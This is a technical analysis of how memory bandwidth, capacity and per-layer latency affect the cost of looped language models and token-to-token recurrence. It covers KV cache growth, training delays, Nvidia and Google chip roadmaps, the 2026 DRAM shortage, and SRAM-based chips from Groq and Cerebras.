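These calculations use round numbers, not measurements, but they show that looping saves memory capacity and not bandwidth. That weakens a common argument for looping. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, call it promising because chips' arithmetic improves much faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth. Their looped model executes 112 layers from 28 stored ones, and it holds 75% fewer parameters than an unlooped 112-layer model that does the same amount of arithmetic. This saves capacity, but in single-user decoding the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for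 weights to arrive from memory, and each loop requires reading the same weights again.

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of looped training, compares a looped model that executes 72 layers with an unlooped model that has 72 separate layers. For a single user, the looped model ran at 245 tokens per second and the unlooped model at 251. The looped model needed 4.6 GiB less memory for weights, which left room for 30 texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 28 for the unlooped model.

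If a model has N layers and runs a block of m of them r times, its executed layers grow by the factor

(N + (r − 1)m) ÷ N

which is 3.25 in the example. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, use the same expression for a single extra pass. If all layers are alike, every term in the decoding formula grows by this factor, so faster memory or shorter delays don't change it. Spreading the model over several chips doesn't either. With Erdil's simplest version, four chips are best for the example model whether or not it loops. Each token then takes 0.51 ms without the loop and 1.64 ms with it.

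On-chip memory (SRAM) is the exception. If the 6 GB block stayed in SRAM, the looped model would read only its other eight layers from HBM, or 2 GB per token. The 104-layer model would still have to read 20 GB with the same amount of SRAM. However, an H100 has only about 50 MB of on-chip cache, so holding the block would take about 120 H100s. Davies and colleagues' all-SRAM chip holds half a gigabyte, so the whole looped model would fit on 16 of them, while the 104-layer model would need 52. The looped model's smaller size therefore helps most on machines that keep all their weights in SRAM.

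A designer could also loop a smaller block. Running four layers 19 times and the other 28 once still gives 104 executed layers, but the looped block takes up only 1 GB.

### Measured values of the delay

Published figures for τ vary widely. Davies and colleagues assumed 4.5 µs per layer. Erdil assumes that each operation takes about 4 µs to start and each exchange between chips takes at least 6.8 µs, with four of each per layer. This gives 16 µs per layer on one chip, which needs no exchanges, and about 52 µs on a server with eight H100s.

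*LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar formula to Ouro-1.4B, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs its 24 layers four times, on a single workstation chip. Each step took 7.8 ms to read 10.07 GB of weights, at an effective 1.29 TB per second, plus a fixed 6.84 ms. Dividing the fixed time by the 96 executed layers gives 71 µs per layer, which is an upper estimate because some of that time may belong to work outside the layers. Much of the fixed time may also be due to software. Zhou and colleagues later combined operations, which reduced the commands the host computer had to issue per step from 504 in an earlier version to 17.

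Sukthanker and Cameron measured even longer times on one H100. A model with 4 billion parameters took 29.2 ms per token without a loop and 36.8 ms with one, and a model with 9 billion took 29.4 and 36.0 ms. They attribute the slowdown to the time needed to read memory, but a fixed delay per layer fits these figures better. Both models have 32 layers and took about the same time, whereas the larger one should have taken about twice as long if memory reads were the limit. At two bytes per weight, the H100 could also read the larger model in under 6 ms.

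| Basis | Machine | Time per executed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Davies and colleagues | more than 16 linked chips | 4.5 µs |
| Erdil, starting operations only | one H100 | 16 µs |
| Erdil, starting operations and exchanging results | eight H100s | 52 µs |
| Zhou and colleagues, fitted | one workstation chip | up to 71 µs |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, total time ÷ layers | one H100 | about 900 µs, including reading |

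With a τ of 16 µs on one chip, the example model takes 1.51 ms per token, or 4.91 ms with its loop. On eight chips with a τ of 52 µs, it takes 1.79 ms, or 5.81 ms with the loop, so the additional chips make this small model slower. Better software could cut these delays a good deal without new hardware.

### How the KV cache grows

The KV cache grows with the number of executed layers unless the passes of a loop share it. *FlashLoop* (2026) reports roughly linear growth with the loop count for Ouro-1.4B and Huginn. Ouro stores 768 KiB per token, four times what it would need without loops. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 24 GiB, about ten times the size of the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the cache made up 84% of the bytes read when Ouro served 8,000-token texts at the batch size with the highest throughput, which by their figures is only about eight texts.

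A large cache also reduces the share of memory that looping saves. Suppose each executed layer in the example stores 4 KiB per token, as in the smallest Llama 3 model. A text of 100,000 tokens then needs 43 GB of cache in either 104-layer design. The looped model takes 51 GB in total and the unlooped one 69 GB, so the saving falls from 69% to 26%. With eight such texts, the saving is 5%. Reading the cache adds 5.3 ms per token for each text, more than the 3.25 ms needed to read the weights.

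Batching can't spread the cost of reading the cache, because each user has a separate one. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, an unlooped model with 244 GB of weights. At 100,000 tokens of context, the machine reads 36 GB of cache for each new token, so with more than about seven users it spends more time reading caches than weights. At $2 per hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens. Looping the entire model four times with separate caches would quadruple the reading of both weights and cache. The stored weights would stay at 244 GB, but each user's cache would grow to 144 GB. Sharing the cache between loops would reduce this cost. *Closing the Loop* halved the cache that way.

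### Running several loops at once

A model can run loops for different tokens at the same time. *InfuseLoop* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that works on several upcoming predictions together. While one prediction is in its eighth loop, the next is in its seventh, and so on down to one that has just begun. All eight pass through the same layers together, so the chip reads the weights once for the whole group. Decoding with eight loops took 23.3% longer than decoding with no loop. In the usual arrangement, it would have taken about eight times as long as with no loop.

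This works because most of the loops for each prediction run before its latest input token exists. That token enters only the final loop, so the model can respond to it with no more serial depth than an ordinary forward pass. The earlier loops can only refine the model's interpretation of older text. Each loop takes its recurrent input from shallower loops, so the longest hidden chain stays at eight passes.

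Running the loops together uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, but a machine serving more users has less to spare. With eight loops, each user counts as eight in the batch, so if the critical batch size is 300, the spare capacity would run out at around 38 users.

### A loop or another written token

In the time that the looped example model takes to produce one token, the same model without a loop can write 3.25 tokens. Both execute 104 layers in a row in that time (3.25 × 32 = 104), and each layer step takes equally long in both. Doubling the bandwidth or halving τ would therefore speed up both equally. The claim that faster serial hardware reduces the time for loops and written tokens alike is correct as long as all the weights come from the same memory and the texts are short.

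It fails when only part of the model fits in SRAM. If the chip running the version that loops a four-layer block can keep that block's 1 GB in SRAM but has to read the other 7 GB from HBM, an extra pass through the block takes little more than τ per layer. Each generated token still requires another pass through the whole model. The table gives the time for one more serial layer step, ignoring the short time needed to read SRAM.

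| Where the weights are | τ | By looping | By writing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in HBM | 16 µs | 47 µs | 47 µs |
| looped block in SRAM, the rest in HBM | 16 µs | 16 µs | 43 µs |
| looped block in SRAM, the rest in HBM | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs | 32 µs |
| all in SRAM | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs |

Shorter delays favor looping only in the mixed case, where they widen its advantage from less than three times to about seven. So the hardware most favorable to hidden depth would have low latency and enough SRAM for a small looped block but not for the whole model. A machine that held everything in SRAM would run hidden steps very fast but wouldn't favor them, because written steps would be just as fast.

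Long chains of thought also favor loops. Suppose the unlooped model writes 3.25 times as many tokens as the looped model to get the same number of serial steps. Their caches end up the same size, but the unlooped model reads its cache 3.25 times as often. The extra reads begin to matter when the cache approaches the 26 GB of weights that the looped model reads for each token. That happens after the looped model has written about 61,000 tokens for one user, or 1,900 for each of 32 users. A long prompt doesn't have this effect, because the unlooped model's cache of it is proportionally smaller, which offsets the extra reads. More bandwidth for reading caches would therefore help the unlooped model more than the looped one.

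Each written token also has fixed costs that a loop avoids, such as computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary and choosing one. On the other hand, operators can speed up writing by speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. If the large model accepts each draft token with probability α, and the small model drafts γ at a time, Erdil gives the average time per token as

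(1 − α)(t<sub>P</sub> + γt<sub>Q</sub>) ÷ (1 − α<sup>γ</sup>)

where t<sub>P</sub> and t<sub>Q</sub> are the times for one pass of the large and the small model. With an acceptance rate of 80%, five drafts and a small model that is ten times as fast, the time falls to 45% of t<sub>P</sub>.

Looped models can also use speculative decoding, and their early loops can produce the drafts. *LoopFill* (2026) describes a system in which drafts at different loop depths share one run of the block. But *LoopCache* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind lost much of their speedup as the batch grew from 1 to 32, because reading the caches took a growing share of the time. Speculative decoding therefore gives neither approach a clear advantage.

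Equal time doesn't guarantee equally good answers. Sukthanker and Cameron added loops to trained models, which increased the arithmetic per token by about 25% to 29%. They compared each looped model with an unlooped twin that had received the same further training and could use the same total arithmetic to write longer answers. On two sets of math problems, the looped model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 48.0% and its twin scored 45.1%, but looping gave no significant benefit at 4 or 9 billion. In one run with the largest model on a broader set of tests, the unlooped twin scored 70.5% and the looped model scored 66.3%, though the twin could write 25% more tokens and took 16% more time. The looped models had at most half a billion tokens of further training to learn to use their loops, so the result is weak evidence about models that loop from the start.

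### Minutes or years of delay in training

Carrying a hidden state from token to token adds little time to decoding but can make training very slow, because the model then has to process each text's tokens in sequence.

Assume that τ is 10 µs and that training takes a million steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The looped example model executes 104 layers in each direction, so its delays add up to

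104 × 2 × 10 µs × 1,000,000 ≈ 35 minutes

compared with 11 minutes for the model without its loop. Now suppose the 32-layer model instead sends its top layer's result back to the bottom at every token, over texts of 100,000 tokens. Its delays come to

32 × 100,000 × 2 × 10 µs × 1,000,000 ≈ 2 years

Measurements suggest that 10 µs is somewhat optimistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, found that an Nvidia A100 chip took at least about 4.5 µs to finish a matrix multiplication, however small the matrices. They allow 9 µs per multiplication to include communication, and count two multiplications per layer in each direction. With their figures, the delays total about an hour for the looped model and 3.7 years for the model with token-to-token recurrence.

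The long estimate applies to a state that travels from the top layer back to the bottom. If each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, the layers can stagger their work, with layer 1 on token 5 while layer 2 is still on token 4. Each text then takes about 100,000 + 32 sequential steps, and the delays at 10 µs each total about 23 days. Shorter texts would also reduce the delays, to about a week even for the top-to-bottom design if each text had 1,000 tokens. Methods for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel are intended to avoid these sequential steps altogether.

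The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a model reads a prompt. If a 32-layer model had to process a 100,000-token prompt one token at a time, a delay of 10 µs per layer would add 32 seconds. An ordinary transformer processes the tokens in parallel, so the same delay adds about a third of a millisecond.

A looped model costs more to train mainly because of its extra arithmetic. Suppose the example's 8 GB hold 8 billion weights and each training step covers 4 million tokens. If 1,000 chips each sustain 1.8 quadrillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes about 30 hours without the loop and 96 hours with it. Looping also increases memory use. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) points out that ordinary training has to store intermediate results from every loop for the backward pass, so the memory for these results grows in proportion to the loop count. The paper's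 method looks for the state at which further loops would change nothing, and it needs the same amount of memory however many loops that takes.

### How delays limit the largest training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a training run can become before data movement, rather than arithmetic, limits it. They model a simplified transformer made only of feed-forward layers and allow three months for training. In their basic calculation, the model has 100 layers, processes 4 million tokens per step and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also assume that chips never fail, so their estimated limits are somewhat high.

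For H100s, they find that chips begin to spend much of their time waiting at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, mainly because of limited bandwidth. The largest run when they wrote was about a hundred times smaller. Delays become a hard barrier later. Every training step takes at least 4 × layers × 9 µs, and the number of steps grows with the size of the model, so the largest possible number of parameters is

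tokens per step × training time ÷ (80 × layers × 9 µs)

This comes to roughly 440 trillion parameters and 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations. Buying more chips can't move this limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The barrier in operations varies with the square of (tokens per step ÷ layers), and it is uncertain how far developers can raise the number of tokens per step. Cutting all delays tenfold would raise the point at which chips start to wait from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to only 10<sup>29</sup> operations, because bandwidth would still limit them. Making the links between servers much faster as well would raise that point to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

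The same formula extends to recurrent designs. Running all 100 layers four times would quadruple the delay per step, so the largest model that could finish training in three months would have about 110 trillion parameters, still far beyond any current plans. Carrying a state from the top layer back to the bottom after each token of a 100,000-token text would multiply the delay by 100,000. The limit would then be about 4.4 billion parameters, trained on 88 billion tokens. Each step of 4 million tokens would also contain only 40 texts to process in parallel, which would leave most of a large cluster idle.

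Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's may allow at most a tenfold cut in delays. Such a cut would raise the limit for this fully sequential design to about 44 billion parameters.

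## Trends in memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect latency

How efficiently a machine can run loops or carry a hidden state depends on how fast it reads its memory, how much memory it has, and the fixed delay τ per layer. Chipmakers have greatly increased memory bandwidth and capacity since 2022, and they publish exact figures for both. They publish much less about delays, which limit long chains of dependent steps.

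### Arithmetic and bandwidth by generation

The table covers Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, the planned Rubin Ultra, and Google's eighth-generation tensor processing units (TPUs). Google makes two versions of these TPUs, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. Arithmetic rates are in quadrillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Arithmetic | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Bandwidth between chips | Operations per byte read |
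|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper, 2022) | 2 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 610 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell, 2024) | 5 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 630 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 910 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (2027, as first announced) | 35 | 1 TB | 32 TB/s | 10 TB/s | 1,090 |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | 6.3 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 970 |
| Google TPU 8i (2026) | 5.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 590 |

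The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, the Blackwell figures from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and the H100's two bandwidths from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. The Rubin Ultra figures are totals that DatacenterDynamics reported for a 144-chip rack, divided by 144. The TPUs' arithmetic rates are half the 4-bit rates that Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, because such chips typically process 8-bit numbers half as fast as 4-bit numbers. The TPUs' link speed comes from Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

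On Nvidia's chips, the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth hardly changed from Hopper to Blackwell, then rose by almost half with Rubin, partly because of a late cut to Rubin's memory bandwidth. Nvidia originally promised 22 TB/s, which would have made the ratio about 800. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, reported that Nvidia had asked for memory speeds well above the HBM4 standard and that suppliers were struggling to reach them. Nvidia lowered its targets in October 2026, as Amir reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). Memory bandwidth fell to 19.2 TB/s and link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, while the arithmetic rate stayed the same, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

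Whether the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth rises or falls also depends on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 1 quadrillion operations per second and Rubin 4 quadrillion, but bandwidth grew faster, so the ratio fell from about 300 operations per byte to about 210. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) reports that Rubin's arithmetic is 1.6 to 5 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra's, depending on the format, while its bandwidth is 2.74 times as high at the speed Nvidia first promised. Nvidia has put most of its extra arithmetic into the shorter formats.

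Google's two chips differ from each other as much as Nvidia's generations do. The TPU 8i, for running models, does 20% less arithmetic than the 8t, for training, but has 32% more memory bandwidth. Google's engineers explained that running models takes more HBM and SRAM per unit of arithmetic than training does, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*. Tom's Hardware reports that the 8t has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, apparently because Google chose an older type of HBM to reduce cost and improve manufacturing yield.

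### Growth rates before and after 2022

Gholami, Yao and colleagues found in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that over 20 years, the arithmetic rate of the fastest server chips grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold. The "memory wall" is an old name for the resulting gap between how fast chips can calculate and how fast they can fetch data. For AI hardware alone, Epoch AI found that the rate of 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year. Its earlier study of 47 chips found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years.

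| Growth every two years | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, over 20 years | 3.0× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Epoch AI, AI hardware | 1.8× (16-bit) | 1.4× | – |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022 to 2026 | 3.0× (8-bit), 2.0× (16-bit) | 2.4× | 1.8× |

Memory bandwidth has thus grown much faster since the H100 than it did before. But this comparison of two chips is weaker evidence than a trend fitted to many, and some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. A table in Ma and Patterson shows that an H100 has five stacks of HBM and Rubin has eight. The additional stacks increased bandwidth by a factor of 1.6, and faster stacks increased it by a further factor of 3.6. HBM4 also doubled the number of data pins per stack to 2,048, after five generations with 1,024. The maximum bandwidth of a single stack rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in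 2026, or about 1.5 times every two years, which is close to the older trend.

Faster memory speeds up both loops and token generation, so growth in bandwidth favors neither. Hardware that can do more arithmetic per byte read from memory helps designs that run loops for several tokens at once. With eight loops running at once, the spare arithmetic capacity runs out at about 38 users on an H100 and 57 on Rubin. Speculative decoding uses the same spare capacity, so ordinary transformers benefit too.

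A rising ratio makes training less efficient for models with token-to-token recurrence. Suppose a model has to process each text one token at a time, and a training step contains 40 texts, as in the earlier example with 100,000-token texts. If the chip rereads the model's weights from HBM for every token, it performs only 80 operations per byte, which would use at most 13% of an H100's arithmetic capacity and 9% of Rubin's.

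Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while the bandwidth of Nvidia's leading chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from the H100 to Rubin. Most of the growth therefore comes from building more chips. Having more chips lets developers serve more users and train on more text in parallel, but it does little to speed up a chain of steps that have to run in order.

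### The memory shortage of 2026

Looping saves memory capacity, so it becomes more attractive when capacity is expensive. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking DRAM memory chips. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold.

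DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

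Memory supply looks likely to stay tight. Industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to cut DRAM supply by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). AI and cloud companies have responded by signing three- to five-year contracts that cover up to 70% of manufacturers' capacity (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Patel and Singh add that shortages of advanced packaging, which joins HBM to the processor, have also repeatedly held back production.

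HBM was becoming more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson found that its price rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of a gigabyte of standard DRAM fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. HBM is harder to make because each stack contains more layers, and the DRAM chips that form those layers are gaining capacity slowly. Quadrupling a chip's capacity used to take three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten. Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long run.

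TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so the memory on one Rubin chip would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700. If a looped model stores 1 TB of weights and an unlooped model with the same number of executed layers stores 4 TB, looping saves $72,000 to $132,000 worth of memory per running copy at those prices.

Looping saves memory capacity but not bandwidth, and each HBM stack supplies both, so an operator can't always benefit from the saving. Running the looped model on a quarter of the stacks would make it about four times slower. Capacity is the tighter limit only when the chip can read its whole memory more than once in the time allowed for each token.

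Rubin takes 15 milliseconds (ms) to read all 288 GB of its memory. If a service produces 20 tokens per second for each user, each token takes 50 ms, which is enough time for Rubin to read its memory 3.3 times. A model that filled the memory could then run its layers three times per token. At 100 tokens per second, Rubin could read only two thirds of its memory per token, so a model that filled the memory would be too slow even without looping. Expensive memory therefore favors looping mainly in slower services.

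Nvidia's response to the shortage may favor loops even more. It had planned stacks of twelve memory layers for Rubin Ultra but is reportedly moving to eight (Wang, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026). A shorter stack holds less but can have the same number of pins, and so the same bandwidth. Kwon reported that Nvidia had tested samples with 192 and 256 GB, down from the 1 TB it first announced (*HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, 2026). If the 192 GB sample is as fast as Rubin, it can read its entire memory in 10 ms.

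Cheaper kinds of memory, by contrast, favor unlooped models. SemiAnalysis described a planned Nvidia chip, Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of graphics memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. The chip reads only 2 TB/s, so reading all of its memory once takes 64 ms. A chip like this has plenty of room for an unlooped model's extra weights but is poorly suited to reading the same weights several times.

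None of this gives developers much reason to carry a hidden state between tokens, which leaves the number of weights unchanged.

Larger on-chip memory could help loops more directly. Google tripled the SRAM in the TPU 8i to 384 MB, so eight of these chips have about 3 GB. They could hold the 1 GB looped block from the earlier 32-layer example, but not the whole 8 GB model. In that case, an extra loop takes less time than generating another token. Eight H100s have only 0.4 GB of on-chip cache. However, Google says it chose the amount of SRAM to hold the KV caches of reasoning models, which would compete with the looped block for space. The looped block of a leading model would also be much larger than 1 GB.

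### Why latency improves more slowly

Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding more wires, as they did when HBM4 doubled the number of pins, but extra wires don't make the first byte arrive sooner. Gholami and colleagues note that memory latency has been even harder to improve than memory bandwidth.

Chipmakers also rarely publish latency figures. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list seven arithmetic rates and several bandwidths, but no latencies. The available figures come from several sources, and most are estimates or assumptions in performance models.

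| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from HBM | 0.01–0.1 µs | Ma and Patterson, rough estimate |
| Light crossing 10 meters of optical fiber | 0.05 µs | speed of light in glass |
| Sending a message to the next chip | about 1 µs | Erdil, assumption |
| One exchange among more than 16 chips | 1.5 µs | Davies and colleagues, assumption |
| Starting one operation on an H100 | about 4 µs | Erdil, assumption |
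| Smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 | about 4.5 µs | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, measurement |
| One exchange among eight H100s | at least 6.8 µs | Erdil, assumption |

Physics sets minimum delays for reading memory and sending signals between chips. A DRAM cell stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, which circuits need time to detect reliably, and signals can't travel faster than light. But the larger delays are 10 to 100 times longer than these minimums and come from the work around each step. The processor has to receive a command, load data and wait for all its units to finish. A message has to pass through network hardware and sometimes switches, which check it for errors and decide where to send it, and then every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

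Better engineering could therefore reduce τ considerably, and Google has begun to work on it. In earlier TPU systems, each chip connected only to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route is

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

The TPU 8i's network, Boardfly, connects four chips on a board, links eight boards directly to one another as a group, and links the groups. The longest route among 1,024 chips is seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi report that this design cuts latency by up to 50% for work that requires a lot of communication. A new unit on each chip combines partial results five times as fast as before. It sits beside the network hardware, so data doesn't have to travel to the main processor or HBM first.

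These changes match the advice of Ma and Patterson, who also work at Google. They recommend networks with fewer hops, switches that add up results as they pass through, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. They also suggest that a chip could use made-up data or an earlier result when a message is late, if the answers remain good enough.

Google's figures are relative and describe its own best cases, so they don't give a value for τ. As a rough illustration, Erdil's estimate of 52 µs per layer on eight H100s includes 16 µs for starting operations and 36 µs for exchanges. If the exchanges took half as long, τ would fall to 34 µs. That would cut the time per token by about a third, from 1.8 ms to 1.2 ms for the 32-layer example on eight of the earlier 8 TB/s chips, and from 5.8 ms to 3.9 ms for its looped version.

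Shorter delays would do little to speed up the training of looped models, since delays added only about half an hour in the earlier example. For the model that sent its top-layer result back to the bottom after every token, delays would have to shrink eightfold to fall from two years in total to three months. Halving them three times would achieve that, but only if the time to start operations fell along with the time to exchange data.

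### Larger groups of chips and optical links

Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, whose fast links let them work on the same layer together. According to Nvidia, the rack holds 20.7 TB of HBM and reads it at 1,400 TB/s. When running a 100-layer model with 1 TB of weights for one user, eight Rubin chips would need 65 µs to read each layer, while the whole rack would need 7 µs. If τ is 16 µs or more, the rack spends most of its time on delays, and faster memory would make little difference. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) likewise lists interconnect latency and coordination among the overheads that become dominant when a model runs on many chips.

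Larger groups reduce the advantages of looping. With 20.7 TB available, an operator has less need to save memory. The rack also reads HBM so quickly that keeping a looped block in SRAM saves at most 7 µs per layer in this example.

Nvidia plans to connect larger groups of chips with co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals into light inside the chip package rather than in a separate module at the edge of the machine. SemiAnalysis reports that the technology will first link chips across several racks in Rubin Ultra's NVL576 system and in NVL1152, a system for the next generation, Feynman. Light can carry fast signals much farther than copper wires, and putting the converter in the package saves power, but this doesn't reduce travel time much. Twenty meters of fiber add only about 0.1 µs, less than the other delays, but a larger group may need more switches and has more chips to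 wait for. Optical links will probably help operators serve large models to many users but do little for either kind of recurrence.

### Roadmaps to 2028 and beyond

Nvidia's public plans extend to 2028, and parts of them have already been delayed. Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027, but Kwon reports that Nvidia has not settled its final specifications. Its larger rack, Kyber, has reportedly been delayed to 2028 by problems with a circuit board inside it (James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). The Rubin Ultra figures in the table at the start are therefore best read as a plan that Nvidia has partly abandoned.

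Nvidia's Feynman is due in 2028, and Jon Peddie Research expects it to have stacked processor dies, a custom version of HBM and a new manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as promising both copper and optical links. Stacking shortens the distance between parts and allows many more connections, but it also makes cooling harder. Ma and Patterson suggest running stacked logic at a lower clock speed to limit the heat. A lower clock speed would suit decoding, which needs little arithmetic, but each dependent operation could take longer.

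Ma and Patterson also want researchers to develop high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the type of memory found in solid-state drives. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, and read at the same 1.6 TB/s. It would need up to twice the power, take microseconds to respond and wear out if written to too often. It would therefore suit weights, which don't change while a model runs, but not the KV cache or a hidden state that changes with every token. If high-bandwidth flash became common, it would make memory capacity much cheaper and weaken the main hardware argument for looping.

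Past growth rates give very different forecasts beyond 2028. If memory bandwidth grows as fast as it did from the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's leading chip will reach about 112 TB/s in 2030. At Epoch AI's slower rate, it will reach about 38 TB/s. Power limits, manufacturing problems or another shortage could keep bandwidth below even the lower forecast. A future chip may also achieve its gains by combining more silicon, at a higher price.

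For long serial computations, this uncertainty about bandwidth matters less than the delay τ. With today's τ of 16 µs on a single chip, the looped 32-layer example would take 1.9 ms per token at 112 TB/s and 2.3 ms at 38 TB/s. Cutting τ to 4.5 µs would reduce these times to 0.7 and 1.1 ms. A chip with the shorter delay would therefore be considerably faster than one with today's delay, even with about a third of the bandwidth.

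## Chips built for low latency, and what they have achieved

An ordinary AI chip decoding for a single user spends most of its time reading weights from HBM or waiting for the fixed delay τ to pass. Several companies have built processors that reduce both. Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in SRAM, while Taalas builds them into the circuit. All three have run language models that outsiders could test, and the results show how short a serial step can already be.

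### Groq's chips at Nvidia

The startup Groq designs chips it calls language processing units (LPUs). In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, and most of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that the resulting product, a rack called Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know* (2026) reports that the rack replaced Rubin CPX, a planned chip with cheap, slow graphics memory.

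One LPU holds 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip, according to NVIDIA. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 GB of SRAM and reads it at 40,000 TB/s.

Fast memory doesn't shorten the exchanges between chips, so Groq also changed how the chips communicate. NVIDIA divides the time for each transfer into the time to move the data and "first bit latency", which covers choosing a link, synchronizing its two ends and resolving conflicts with other transfers. When there are few users, the messages are tiny, and first bit latency can take up most of the transfer time. LPUs avoid nearly all of this latency because their timing is completely predictable. A compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the chips, decides in advance on which clock cycle each piece of data will cross each link. The sending chip doesn't have to request a transfer,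 and the receiving chip can use the data on arrival. The chips also send results in 320-byte pieces while still calculating the rest.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on an LPX system. For one user, it produced a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so context length made almost no difference. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* gives the model's ordinary speed as 35 tokens per second. The fastest competing service reached about a quarter of LPX's speed, but StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia provided a private system before release, while the competing figures come from public services with live customers.

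The main drawback is capacity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that one rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second on the same model. If that is the total for all users, the rack's 256 chips can serve only about three people at once at the record speed. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) says limited SRAM meant Groq's chips produced too few tokens per watt for large installations without a specific customer in mind.

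Nvidia therefore sells LPX as a companion to its Rubin racks. In one arrangement, Rubin GPUs process the prompt, hold the KV cache and compute attention, while the LPUs run the feed-forward steps. In another, the LPUs draft tokens for speculative decoding and the GPUs check them. Nvidia's performance curves show up to five times the speed per user at the fast end of the range, but ServeTheHome notes that total efficiency falls as more work moves to LPUs.

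### Cerebras's wafer

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many separate chips. Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as one chip, so results can travel between its processors without leaving the silicon. In *Cerebras Inference*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the company's current design, the WSE-3, as 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory.

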